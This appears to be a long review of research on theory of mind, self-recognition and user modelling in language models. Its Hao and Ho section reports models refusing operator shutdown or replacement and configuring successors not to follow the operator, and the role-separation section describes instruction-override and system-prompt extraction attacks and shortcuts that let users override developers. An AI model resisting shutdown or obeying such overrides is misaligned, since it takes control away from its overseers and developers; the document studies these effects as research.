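In 2024, Strachan and colleagues gave models and people a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. Cuzzolin notes that LLaMA2, an open model, beat people only at recognising faux pas. People, too, did worse on Ullman's altered stories than on the originals, though still better than the models. Failing an altered story therefore does not prove that theory of mind is absent.

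### How a model can pass without tracking beliefs

The classic tests and many variations on them appear in the text that models train on. A model could learn from these that the right answer is usually the object's original location. It could also use general knowledge as a shortcut. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there.

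Hu and colleagues also describe "training away", in which a developer trains a model on the items it failed. They compare this to a multiplication program that consists of a table of answers. Each time the program fails, someone adds the missing answer, so its score rises but it never learns to multiply. Outsiders can't rule out training away for models they can use only through a company's servers.

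The review distinguishes two questions: whether a model gives the same answers as people, and whether it reaches them by the same computation. Most of the favourable studies address the first question and most of the critical ones the second, so both sides can be right.

Testing models on new stories reduces the risk that they have memorised the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories that models handle poorly. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored slightly above chance on these stories. Further training on such stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. This shows that models can learn the task, but they could have learned the program's style of story rather than a general way of tracking beliefs.

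### Answering questions about beliefs and using the answers

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that can report what a character knows also use it to predict and judge the character's actions. In one of its 1,147 two-sentence stories, a can of crisps in a supermarket contains mould, and Mary picks it up and walks to the cashier. The story never mentions what she sees or thinks. The model has to say whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. Random guessing would be right half the time on each of the three questions.

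| Model | Awareness (% correct) | Behaviour (% correct) | Judgement (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Four of these models scored below 50% on judgement, so they were not guessing. They usually called Mary's purchase unreasonable, although they had correctly answered that she didn't know about the mould. This looks like projection, since they judged her by information that only the reader has. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Even when it reasoned step by step, GPT-4o predicted that her neighbour would keep away and call animal control.

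A model might also take "reasonable" to be asking whether buying mouldy crisps is a good idea. But that wouldn't explain the errors about behaviour, and people answer the three questions more consistently than models do.

Gu and colleagues then put the awareness question and the model's own answer to it into the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 97% on behaviour and 84% on judgement. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B also rose above 80% on behaviour, but reached only 42% and 26% on judgement. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped less and left all three below 40% on judgement.

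Lombardi and Lenci also scored each model on the actions it chose. In one of their stories, a character asks another to open a window with a broken handle, and the best response depends on who knows about the handle. GPT-4o-mini often chose actions that didn't fit the characters' beliefs.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory of mind benchmarks are broken because they do not test whether a model adapts to a partner. They call predicting another agent's behaviour *literal* theory of mind, and responding well to that behaviour *functional* theory of mind. People who design tests for humans measure literal theory of mind and assume the functional kind, because a person who can predict someone's behaviour normally uses the prediction.

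They measured the second by *regret*, the reward the best possible response would have earned minus the reward the model earned. In a game of rock, paper, scissors where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, paper earns 1 per round against an opponent who always plays rock. A player who chooses all three moves equally often earns (1 + 0 − 1) / 3 = 0 on average, so its regret is 1 per round.

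Over 100 rounds against opponents who never changed their move, Llama-2 70B predicted the next move correctly 96.8% of the time. Yet its regret was 0.97 per round, and playing the best reply to its own predictions would have reduced that to 0.05. Playing each move equally often is a sound strategy against an unknown opponent because nobody can exploit it, but it makes no use of what the model has learned about the current opponent. A simple program that learned from past rounds had a regret of 0.08. Llama-3 70B did worse than that program even when the prompt included the opponent's actual next move.

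A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason before answering, showed the opposite pattern. Its regret was only 0.07, but it predicted the opponent correctly just 64% of the time. Against an opponent that responded to the model's previous moves, its regret rose to 0.91. At least in these models, then, a model can predict an opponent well without responding well, or the reverse.

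### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

Hu and colleagues respond to such failures with a distinction from linguistics and psychology between *competence* (what a system can do) and *performance* (what it does on a particular task). A model may be able to represent a character's belief and still fail because the test also demands something else. Ullman's transparent bag, for example, tests whether the model understands transparency and can combine that understanding with the rest of the story. Long texts, extra characters and unfamiliar words add other such demands. Similarly, developmental psychologists have found that children show some theory of mind earlier when the tests demand less.

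The wording of a story can also mislead. A child watching puppets can see what matters, but a reader expects every sentence to be relevant. If a story says that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag, the reader may infer that Sam has to rely on the label. Hu and colleagues recommend testing these extra demands separately and measuring people's scores rather than assuming they would be 100%. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that the distinction between performance and competence also applies to high scores, which need not show competence.

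The reminder experiment in *SimpleToM* supports this reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could evidently use its knowledge of what Mary had missed once the prompt included a reminder. The evidence is weaker for the other two models, which still misjudged her more often than not. However, a model's knowledge does little for a user if the model doesn't use it. An assistant that could report that the user missed the move, but gives directions as if the user had seen it, has still projected.

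### Tests from 2026

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) replaced stories with a word game. Two copies of a model try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. One plays a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". If both know the other's job, the natural choice is "stitches", which suits both. If only the tailor knows, the tailor should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring. If neither knows, the researchers expect "bicycle", the only word unrelated to either job.

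Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choices nearly every time in the first two versions. The 13 other models, mostly small open ones, typically did so only 20–30% of the time in the second. In the third version, almost all models failed unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew, and even Gemini struggled. Usually at least one player had chosen the word for its own job, which Rocca and colleagues count as projection.

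The expected answer in the third version is debatable because a tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list might guess that the other player is a surgeon. Rocca and colleagues have not yet tested how often people choose "bicycle".

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents household tasks in a simulated home. Each agent could enter only some rooms, had private information and could send only a few messages. The researchers scored whether the team completed the task, then asked each agent what its teammates knew. To rule out moving around the house as the obstacle, the researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when they shared all the information.

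None of the seven models, which included GPT-5.4 and o3, completed any task in the harder half on all three attempts. They succeeded on 3–8% of single attempts but answered 45% of the questions about teammates correctly. Low scores were to be expected, because Juneja and colleagues had generated these tasks largely from examples that current models, including GPT-5.4, had failed. On the standard half, the two Gemini models completed about 40% of tasks but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly, so models do not always report beliefs better than they act on them.

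The researchers examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one, an agent knew which cabinet the team needed but told its teammates only after they had put the object on the wrong one.

Results also vary with the type of test. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) found that 22 models, including GPT-5.1, performed unevenly across 46 types. Strong models now reliably notice that a character in a short story has missed something, but they are less reliable when they have to use that information to act, especially over many steps. Developers have since released stronger models than any in these studies, so the scores are probably out of date.

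### Negotiations with known answers

A conversation between two agents can look cooperative even if neither understands what the other wants. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses negotiations in which the partner's wishes and the best possible deals are known exactly.

Two agents negotiate a job offer or a supply contract by settling five issues, each with five outcomes. Each agent has a private table that divides 100 points among the issues, and a minimum score below which it should refuse a deal. Two issues allow a trade that benefits both agents because they value the issues differently. On one issue their interests are directly opposed, and another matters little to either. On the last, the *compatible* issue, both want the same outcome and only have to notice that they agree. A program can score all 5⁵ = 3,125 possible deals and find those that are *Pareto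 optimal*, meaning that neither agent could do better without the other doing worse.

Models from two families held 160 negotiations, half under instructions to be honest about their priorities and half with permission to mislead. They reached a deal 96.2% of the time, in about six turns. The table compares their deals with deals chosen at random from all those both sides would accept.

| Outcome | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deal |
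|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimal | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Best outcome on the compatible issue missed | 76.6% | 75.2% |

Negotiating saved a little value overall, but the agents did no better than chance on the compatible issue, where both sides want the same outcome and success depends most on understanding the partner. Deception explains little of this, because the honest agents lost almost as much value as those allowed to mislead. People also tend to assume conflict where their interests agree.

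To test what the agents had understood, Li and colleagues gave a model fixed transcripts of the negotiations and asked it to report the partner's priorities. They ran the test 2,880 times, varying one factor at a time. When the model read as one of the negotiators, it identified the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised that the compatible issue was compatible only 36.9% of the time. An outside reader did about as well as a negotiator.

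In the test for projection, the outside reader had a private points table that either matched the partner's or inverted it. The reader identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time with the matching table and 51.6% with the inverted one, a difference of 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 19.1). The transcript was identical in both versions, so the reader's answers should have been the same. A reader that only projected would have scored 100% with the matching table, so the transcript also mattered.

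In these scenarios the two negotiators always had different top priorities, so one who projected their own onto the partner would always be wrong. But if the characters in a benchmark happen to want what the model wants, projection will raise the model's score.

Other changes mattered less. Rewriting the partner's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone changed accuracy by 5.3 points. Describing the partner as senior or junior did not affect accuracy about the top priority, although the reader predicted that a senior partner would hold out for about one point more.

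Li and colleagues also asked the reader what its partner believed the reader's top priority was. The answer matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. They conclude that agents track the conversation better than they track the partner's mind. But the same model answered all the probes, so high agreement is unsurprising, because the model was predicting what it would itself say about the same transcript from the partner's side.

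Another result from the same probe also suggests projection. In 68.8% of cases, the reader said that the partner had identified the reader's true top priority, but the partner had done so in only 51.2%. The reader apparently overestimated how much of its private table the partner could infer, much as people do under the curse of knowledge.

The study doesn't establish that poor models of the partner caused the poor deals. Negotiations with more accurate readings captured the compatible issue somewhat more often (26.7% compared with 18.8%) but lost nearly as much value overall.

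### How models encode a character's belief

Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether it represents a character's belief separately from the facts. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) did this with Mistral-7B, a small open model, in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, with or without Noor seeing. The team followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk," then trained probes to read from the model's activations whether the statement was true and whether the character believed it.

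The probes read *attention heads*, the parts of the network that carry information between words. Many heads revealed whether the statement was true. Most revealed nothing about Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers revealed it with over 80% accuracy, and some heads encoded both the statement's truth and her belief. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar results for a model that processes video.

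Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this information. While it answered questions, they shifted the activations of selected heads in the direction that represented the character holding a false belief.

| Questions answered correctly | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after | DeepSeek-7B before | DeepSeek-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character has a false belief | 33% | 66% | 47% | 74% |
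| Character has a true belief | 95% | 85% | 73% | 63% |
| Both versions of a story | 31% | 58% | 37% | 38% |

Shifts in random directions barely changed the models' answers, so the answers depend on these representations. Shifting along the direction found with questions about beliefs also raised Mistral's accuracy in predicting what characters with false beliefs would do, from 30% to 40%.

The bottom row is the most informative, because a model could do better on false beliefs just by saying more often that characters are wrong. That may explain most of the change in DeepSeek-7B. With the push, Mistral got both versions right nearly twice as often. Because the push was the same in every story, it could have this effect only if Mistral's activations already distinguished the two versions. The information was apparently there, but the facts influenced Mistral's answers too much, which fits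 the reply by Hu and colleagues.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes how a model answers a question about what a character believes. Suppose Ana fills a jug with milk and Ben fills a cup with tea, and neither sees what the other does. The model labels each character, object and content as first or second in the story. It then stores each content under a pair of labels, so milk goes under "first character, first object". A question about what Ana thinks is in the jug produces the same pair, which the model uses to look up the label "first content". A second lookup turns that label into the word "milk".

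A question about Ana and the cup would produce the pair "first character, second object", which matches nothing. The character is part of the address, so the lookup doesn't return "tea" just because the cup contains tea. A model that stored contents by object alone would attribute the reader's knowledge to Ana.

The model isn't a character in Noor's story, so the belief that Zhu and colleagues describe as the model's own is just an all-knowing account of what happens in the story. Distinguishing those facts from Noor's belief is easier than distinguishing what the model knows from what its user knows. Ackerman introduced a game in 2026 that compares how well models model themselves with how well they model others.

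## Whether language models can tell themselves from others

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, Ackerman (2026) made models players in a story, so they could miss events just like the other characters.

### A game of asking, telling and passing

The model plays as A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. A text describes who enters and leaves a room, and who puts which object into a bag, a box or a basket there. Players can't see inside the containers, and a player outside the room learns only who comes and goes. At the end, the game announces which player must name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer, the model may ask or tell a player what a container holds, or pass. Asking or telling loses half a point, but passing doesn't.

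| Condition | Who has to answer | What the model has to work out | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | The model | Whether it may have missed a change | Ask B if so, otherwise pass |
| Teammate's knowledge | B | Whether B missed a change | Tell B if so, otherwise pass |
| True or false belief | B, who has left the room | Whether what B last saw is still true | Tell B if not, otherwise pass |
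| Teammate or opponent | A player who may lack information | Which team that player is on | Ask or tell for its own team, pass or lie for the other |

A model that always acted or always passed would be right half the time in each condition. Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 on 26 scenarios, running each scenario ten times with different objects and containers. Some models had to state their action immediately, others could reason in writing first, and some played both ways. Ten people recruited from online groups on AI alignment also played and did well in all four conditions.

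The table shows the percentage of correct answers from seven of the more capable models when they had to answer immediately. For the last column, the models received a list of what each player knew instead of the story.

| Condition | GPT-5.2 | Average of the seven | Average with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 50.0 | 53.2 | 91.9 |
| Teammate's knowledge | 98.3 | 89.3 | 98.1 |
| True or false belief | 98.3 | 64.3 | 97.4 |
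| Teammate or opponent | 78.0 | 60.9 | 76.6 |

Recent models matched people at noticing what a teammate had missed, but no model did much better than chance at noticing what it might have missed itself. Five of the seven models scored exactly 50% on self-knowledge, the score a model gets by passing every time. According to Ackerman, models began to succeed with other players from GPT-5 onward, although GPT-4o also scored 90% on the teammate's knowledge.

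A model would score well on the teammate's knowledge if it simply told B what is in the container whenever B had left the room. This rule fails when B has left but still has a correct belief about the contents, and only GPT-5.2 did well in that condition. Without written reasoning, models tended to tell B things that B already believed. But a similar rule, asking B whenever the model itself had left the room, would have solved the self-knowledge condition, and the models didn't apply it.

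In one self-knowledge scenario, all four players are in the room, C puts an apple in the box, and the model leaves. The model is then told that it will be asked what is in the box. GPT-5 passed when it answered at once. When it could reason in writing first, it noted that the story mentioned no events after it left, and then that it would not have seen any. The other three were still in the room and could have moved the apple, and C and D might lie, so it gave up half a point to ask B.

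Passing can be a reasonable choice here. If B answers truthfully, asking earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. Passing earns p on average, where p is the probability that the apple is still in the box, so a player who thinks the apple has probably stayed put should pass. But this doesn't explain the whole gap. Ackerman also asked six of the models directly whether they knew for certain what the container held, with no points at stake. They were right 61.5% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the same question about B. With the list, which reminded them that things can happen while they are out of the room, six of the seven models always chose correctly under the same scoring.

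Written reasoning largely closed the gap. The best models were nearly perfect in all four conditions, and several recent ones matched people on self-knowledge. Their reasoning often listed who had been where. Models that called themselves "I" in their reasoning did better than those that used "you", but only up to a point, because the heaviest users of "I" tended to insist that they knew things. Reasoning also made models more likely to lie to opponents, though the newest versions lied less than earlier ones.

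Ackerman concludes that models have trouble seeing themselves as one more player under the same rules. But the story describes the moves that B misses and leaves out the ones that the model misses, so the model may be bad at reasoning about events that nobody mentions, whoever missed them. A scenario in which B and the model leave the room together would separate the two explanations. If the model then also claimed that B knew what was in the box, the problem would not be specific to the self.

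Children find this hard too. Ackerman cites a 2012 study in which children showed a similar ability only after age five, later than many pass the Maxi test. An assistant with this weakness might send its user to Archive without considering that somebody could have moved the file again since the assistant last looked.

### Finding oneself in a mirror

In Ackerman's game, the model is told which player it is, but in *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) the agent has to find out which body is its own. Eight vision-language models, which take images as well as text, each steered a simulated humanoid robot around a room. The robot's camera never showed the robot's body directly, but the room contained an unmarked mirror. The agent had to work out its body colour and walk to whichever of three cubes matched it. Guessing would succeed a third of the time, and each model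 made 21 attempts per version of the test. The table shows the success rates of five of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Mirror | No mirror | Mirror, but told the wrong colour | Mirror and other robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 52 | 14 | 67 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71 | 14 | 43 | 67 |
| GPT-5.1 | 52 | 19 | 52 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 38 | 38 | 71 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 10 | 0 | 24 | 33 |

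The weaker models usually looked in the mirror but didn't use what they saw. Without a mirror, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still named a colour for itself in every attempt. Its 52% success rate may be luck, since guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time. When its instructions began by calling it a robot of the wrong colour, it looked in the mirror every time and still failed in 18 of 21 attempts. This is adoption, because a false statement about the agent replaced what the agent could see.

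In the version with other robots, one to six of them, some in similar or identical colours, moved around the room and also appeared in the mirror. The agent was supposed to find the reflection that moved when it did, much as babies can pick out their own legs on a video screen. Three models succeeded far more often than guessing would explain, but the other five scored between 19% and 38%.

It is unclear whether the three successful models used the match between action and reflection. They received one image at a time, with only a short text record of the previous step, which makes movements hard to compare. They could have relied on another cue, such as which figure faced the camera. A mirror with a delay would test this, because it would break the match without changing the reflection's appearance. The scores are also noisy, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among other robots than alone,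 although that task should have been harder.

### Several speakers in one text

A chat model receives everything as one stream of text: the developer's instructions (the *system message*), the user's messages, its own earlier replies, and any documents or search results. Short labels mark where each speaker's part begins and ends. A word looks the same whoever wrote it, so the network has to carry information about the speaker from the labels to the words between them. The labels aren't always enough, and models that talk to each other sometimes stop keeping to their roles altogether.

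*The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied whether models learn to use these labels. It tested whether models separate system messages from user messages, not whether they separate their own replies from other text, but in both cases the network has to learn who wrote what.

One experiment used a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to resist users who try to override the developer's instructions. A sentence telling the model to ignore its constraints was inserted in either the user's message or the developer's system message. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the developer. Before this training, it refused 100% and 74% of the time, respectively. The training taught the model to react to a suspicious sentence and made it less sensitive to who was speaking.

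The team then trained a small Llama model on about 2,300 harmless examples. In one, the system message is an instruction to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The model should classify the question, not answer it. After this training, 33% of attempts to extract the model's system message failed, up from 4%.

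But when the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages, the model's output hardly changed. It followed whichever text resembled the tasks it had seen in system messages. In the training examples, the role and the type of task always went together, so a model could rely on either. The shared trials in the umbrella game leave the leak undetermined for the same reason. Adding a contrastive signal, in the form of swapped examples where the same words call for a different response depending on who wrote them, raised resistance to extraction to 96%.

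The retrained model had learned another shortcut, treating the earliest text as the instruction. Putting a few harmless general sentences before the real instruction made it obey the user instead. Blank tokens in the same place had a similar effect, so the instruction's distance from the start mattered, not the content of the sentences.

Wang and colleagues expected the model to find other shortcuts even if they added examples to block this one too, so they strengthened the marker itself. A language model receives a position number with every token, and they left a gap in the numbering between the two speakers, which changed the number of every token in the user's message. If the system message ended at position 8, the user's message might start at 521 instead of 9. With the original examples, this raised resistance to extraction from 33% to 62% in Llama and from 70% to 92% in Gemma, another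 small model. It helped less against attempts to make the model grant access without a password (from 33% to 37% in Llama and from 37% to 50% in Gemma), and Llama did slightly worse on one other kind of attack. Training the labels themselves, which mark only the edges of a message rather than every word in it, had little effect.

### Recognising one's own words

A label can also be wrong, as when developers write the opening of a model's reply under the assistant's label and let the model continue. The model would have to recognise its own writing to notice that someone else wrote the opening.

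A language model that is shown its own text in a new conversation has no memory of writing it and can recognise it only by style. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tests this by showing a model one text by a person and one of its own, then asking it to match two new texts to the same two authors. Early results on self-recognition conflicted. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), one team found in 2024 that models could identify their own outputs to some extent, while another found that they instead picked the answer they considered best.

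Most models still failed to recognise their own writing in 2025. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, write 2,000 texts and then judge who had written them. When asked whether they had written a text, the models were right on average 82% of the time for texts of about 100 words and 72% for texts of about 500. A model that always said no would have been right 90% of the time. When the models had to choose the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10–11% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts.

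In their reasoning, the models often attributed good writing to GPT and Claude. Some also lacked basic facts about themselves. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a made-up name, and GLM, a Chinese model, identified itself as Claude in half of the trials. A model that is wrong about its identity could recognise its own style and still give the wrong answer. Bai and colleagues suggest training models with a contrastive loss to separate their own texts from those of other models.

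Newer models are much better at a related task. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), five models read stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models and were asked to name the model that wrote each one, without a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon identified the company behind more than 97% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but they rarely named the exact model. Opus 5.5 never correctly named any of the 24 models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same company instead.

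This seems to be general knowledge of styles rather than self-knowledge, because Opus 5.5 recognises its competitors' writing as well as its own company's. All three models also attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, another Chinese model, to Claude. Desai and colleagues connect this with Anthropic's report that Kimi's developer had trained on Claude's outputs. A model trained on another's text can apparently copy the other's style so closely that even Claude models mistake its writing for Claude's.

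Models also react differently to their own text even when they aren't asked to identify it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured this using *entropy*, the uncertainty in a model's prediction of the next token. Entropy is H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible token. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, while a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. Five chat models each read all five models' answers to the same 20 prompts, and each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. A version of Llama without chat training showed no such difference.

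The researchers traced the effect through OLMo-3's training, using the versions its developers published from each stage. After training on example dialogues, the model was more certain when reading its own text than when reading other models' text, but only if the text was labelled as the assistant's. If the text was labelled as the user's, the model was less certain on its own. A later stage, which trained the model to favour preferred answers, extended the effect to text under any label.

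Low entropy doesn't prove that the model recognises an author. A model's own text consists mostly of words to which it assigned high probability, and a run of such words makes its next prediction more certain, even in a network without chat training. G. and Lindsey found activations that track how surprising each word is and that influence entropy in this way, but they don't know how the model determines whether a text is its own.

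In another experiment, they asked Llama-3.1-70B directly whether it had written the start of its reply. The user's request was to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and the researchers wrote the first words of the reply, "Haggis is". The model could usually report that these words were not its own. When the researchers replaced its stored activations for the request with those for a request to describe haggis, the reply stayed the same, but the model no longer reported an insertion. It apparently compares the text with what it was going to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a similar check. This check did not depend on the activations that track surprise, so a model can react to its own text in one way and report on it in another.

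The stored intention works much like the brain's copy of a motor command. It exists only for the model's own words, so it helps distinguish them from others' words even when the label is wrong. It does not help in a new conversation, where the intention is gone and only the style remains.

### One's own habits and other people's

Models can also learn facts about their own behaviour without being told them. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on several hundred choices, such as one between a guaranteed $50 and a 50% chance of $100. The training answer was always the riskier option, but the examples never used words like "risk". When asked to describe its attitude to risk in one word, the model mostly answered "bold", "aggressive" or "reckless". A version trained on the opposite choices always answered "cautious".

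The model also attributed the trait to others, though less strongly than to itself. When asked how risk-seeking "my friend Lucy" was, it tended to describe her as fairly risk-seeking too. Its training data contained only its own choices, which gave no evidence of whether the habit was unique to the model or shared by everyone.

Betley and colleagues then added training examples that asked what six other people would choose, paired with the answers GPT-4o gave before fine-tuning. This removed the projection almost completely and hardly weakened the model's description of itself. It also worked for people not in these examples, such as Freddie Mercury. This comes close to the experiment that is missing for game-playing agents, because the researchers measured projection with and without a contrastive signal, which came from the choice of training examples and required no special loss. In further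 experiments, models that had learned different policies for different personas could match each policy to the right persona.

### What "I" refers to

All these tests assume it is clear what the model's self is. A person's body largely determines this, but the same model can run on thousands of machines at once. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained versions of five open models to identify with their weights, the running process and its current conversation (the *instance*), their model family, their goal, or their preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that stated what "I" refers to and when that thing ends. The dialogues expressed no preferences, including any wish to survive.

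The researchers then asked each version to approve or reject proposals. The table gives averages over the five models. The first column shows how much more often a version refused to let an operator end or replace the thing it identified with.

| Identifies with | Rise in refusals (percentage points) | Calls an identical copy itself (%) | Accepts replacement by an identical copy (%) | Accepts replacement by an unrelated system (%) | Approves an extra copy of itself (%) |
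|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 |
| Weights | 45 | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 |
| Instance | 52 | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 |
| Model family | 27 | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 |
| Goal | 8 | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 |
| Preferences | 24 | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 |

The training often made the models more willing to give up things they did not identify with, rather than more protective in general. It also changed how they treated other systems. A model that identified with its weights usually agreed to hand over its work and shut down if its replacement was an identical copy, but rarely if the replacement was unrelated. A model that identified with its instance refused in both cases, since its own process would end either way.

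Some of these answers follow directly from the training text. A model that has learned that anything with the same weights is itself will identify a copy as itself. The refusals are more surprising, because nothing in the dialogues stated that ending was bad. The models presumably learned that from pre-training text, where most characters would rather go on existing.

A model that identifies with a copy of itself doesn't automatically know what that copy knows. Two copies of an assistant could share weights and goals, yet only one might have seen the colleague move the budget file. Hao and Ho did not test whether models that identify with their copies still keep track of such differences. If they don't, identifying with more copies could lead a model to project its own knowledge onto others more often.

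Hao and Ho also let the models decide how to set up a more capable successor. The untrained models had it follow the human operator 96% of the time. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so only 41–46% of the time, and made the successor a continuation of themselves about as often. The models chose from a fixed list in imagined situations, and the researchers trained each version only once, so the results don't show what such a model would do with real control over its successor.

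## How models represent their users and overseers

A chat model also has to work out who it is talking to. Its *user model* is whatever it infers and represents about that person. Two stages of training favour a user model, though developers don't program one in.

In pre-training, a network predicts text by millions of people, and it predicts better if it infers what kind of person is writing. Suppose children write 10% of the posts on a forum, and the next word is "homework" with probability 0.2 if the writer is a child and 0.02 if the writer is an adult. A network that doesn't infer who is writing gives "homework" a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.038. If the word comes next, the loss is 3.27. A network that has already assigned a 90% probability to the writer being a child gives "homework" a probability of 0.182, for a loss of 1.70.

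In preference training, raters compare pairs of replies, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. People prefer replies that suit them, and a ten-year-old asking about volcanoes wants a different answer from a geologist. Preference training therefore rewards a model for inferring who is asking, but only as far as the inference leads to replies the rater prefers.

Most benchmarks score only the assistant's replies, which reveal little about what the model expects of the user. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) therefore proposes letting the model write the user's next message.

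### Reading and changing the user model

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for an internal model of the user in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model. They generated 13,900 conversations by having language models role-play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They ended each conversation with a sentence in the assistant's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes to predict the user's attribute from the activations at the last word. The best probes were correct on about 94–98% of held-out conversations.

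The team then pushed the activations towards one group or another while the chatbot answered 30 questions per attribute. When they used the more effective of two sets of probes, GPT-4 correctly matched answers to groups 93–100% of the time. When asked about transport to Hawaii, for example, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low in the chatbot's user model, it said there were no direct flights, even though whether direct flights exist doesn't depend on the user.

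The probes' accuracy is weaker evidence of a user model than it looks. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on counts of short text sequences from the same conversations, without the model's activations. It was right 92–98% of the time, about as often as the probes. The role-played users had been told to make their attribute evident, so a probe could succeed by picking up their wording. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out a user model. The Hawaii result doesn't depend on those scores, but the researchers may have pushed the model towards cheap travel in general rather than towards a belief about this user.

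Real users seldom state their income. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) trained probes on stereotyped cues in users' introductions. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that probes of this kind scored 0.98–0.99 on planted cues, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.39–0.43 on what models inferred from natural conversation.

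Holmov and colleagues train their own method on what the model believes about the user, whether or not it is true. They show a model a conversation, ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, and treat its probabilities for the answers as its beliefs. A second copy of the model gets the same questions, but instead of the conversation it receives only 128 numbers computed from the first copy's activations. Training adjusts how the method computes and inserts those numbers until the second copy gives the same answers as the first, so the numbers must encode the first copy's beliefs about the user.

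Editing these numbers changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer about the user in 78% of attempts, compared with 21% for standard activation steering and 13% for random changes. The edits were not very precise, since they also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time. Changing the user's inferred intentions affected whether the model refused the same harmful request. For an average conversation, the three models in the study represented the user as male, European, middle-income and well-intentioned.

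### Human and AI partners

A user may also be another AI system. *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, an undated set of slides by Metzgar on work in progress, describes 2,000 conversations between copies of LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. The instructions told one copy that it was talking either to a human, such as Rebecca, or to an AI, such as GPT-4. That copy's style differed between the two cases on 17 of 23 measures. It asked more questions, used more filler words and talked more about mental states with supposed humans, and was more polite with supposed AIs.

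The words "a human" in the instructions might have caused this regardless of what they referred to. To check, Metzgar gave other copies of the model the same words as a meaningless code word, and none of the 23 measures differed. Probes identified the supposed partner with up to 79.5% accuracy, but reached only 55% for the code word, where chance is 50%. Garg's objection still applies, because the conversations differed in style and the probes could have detected that instead. But pushing the activations along the probes' directions changed 13 of 21 measures of style, so the model does seem to use the information.

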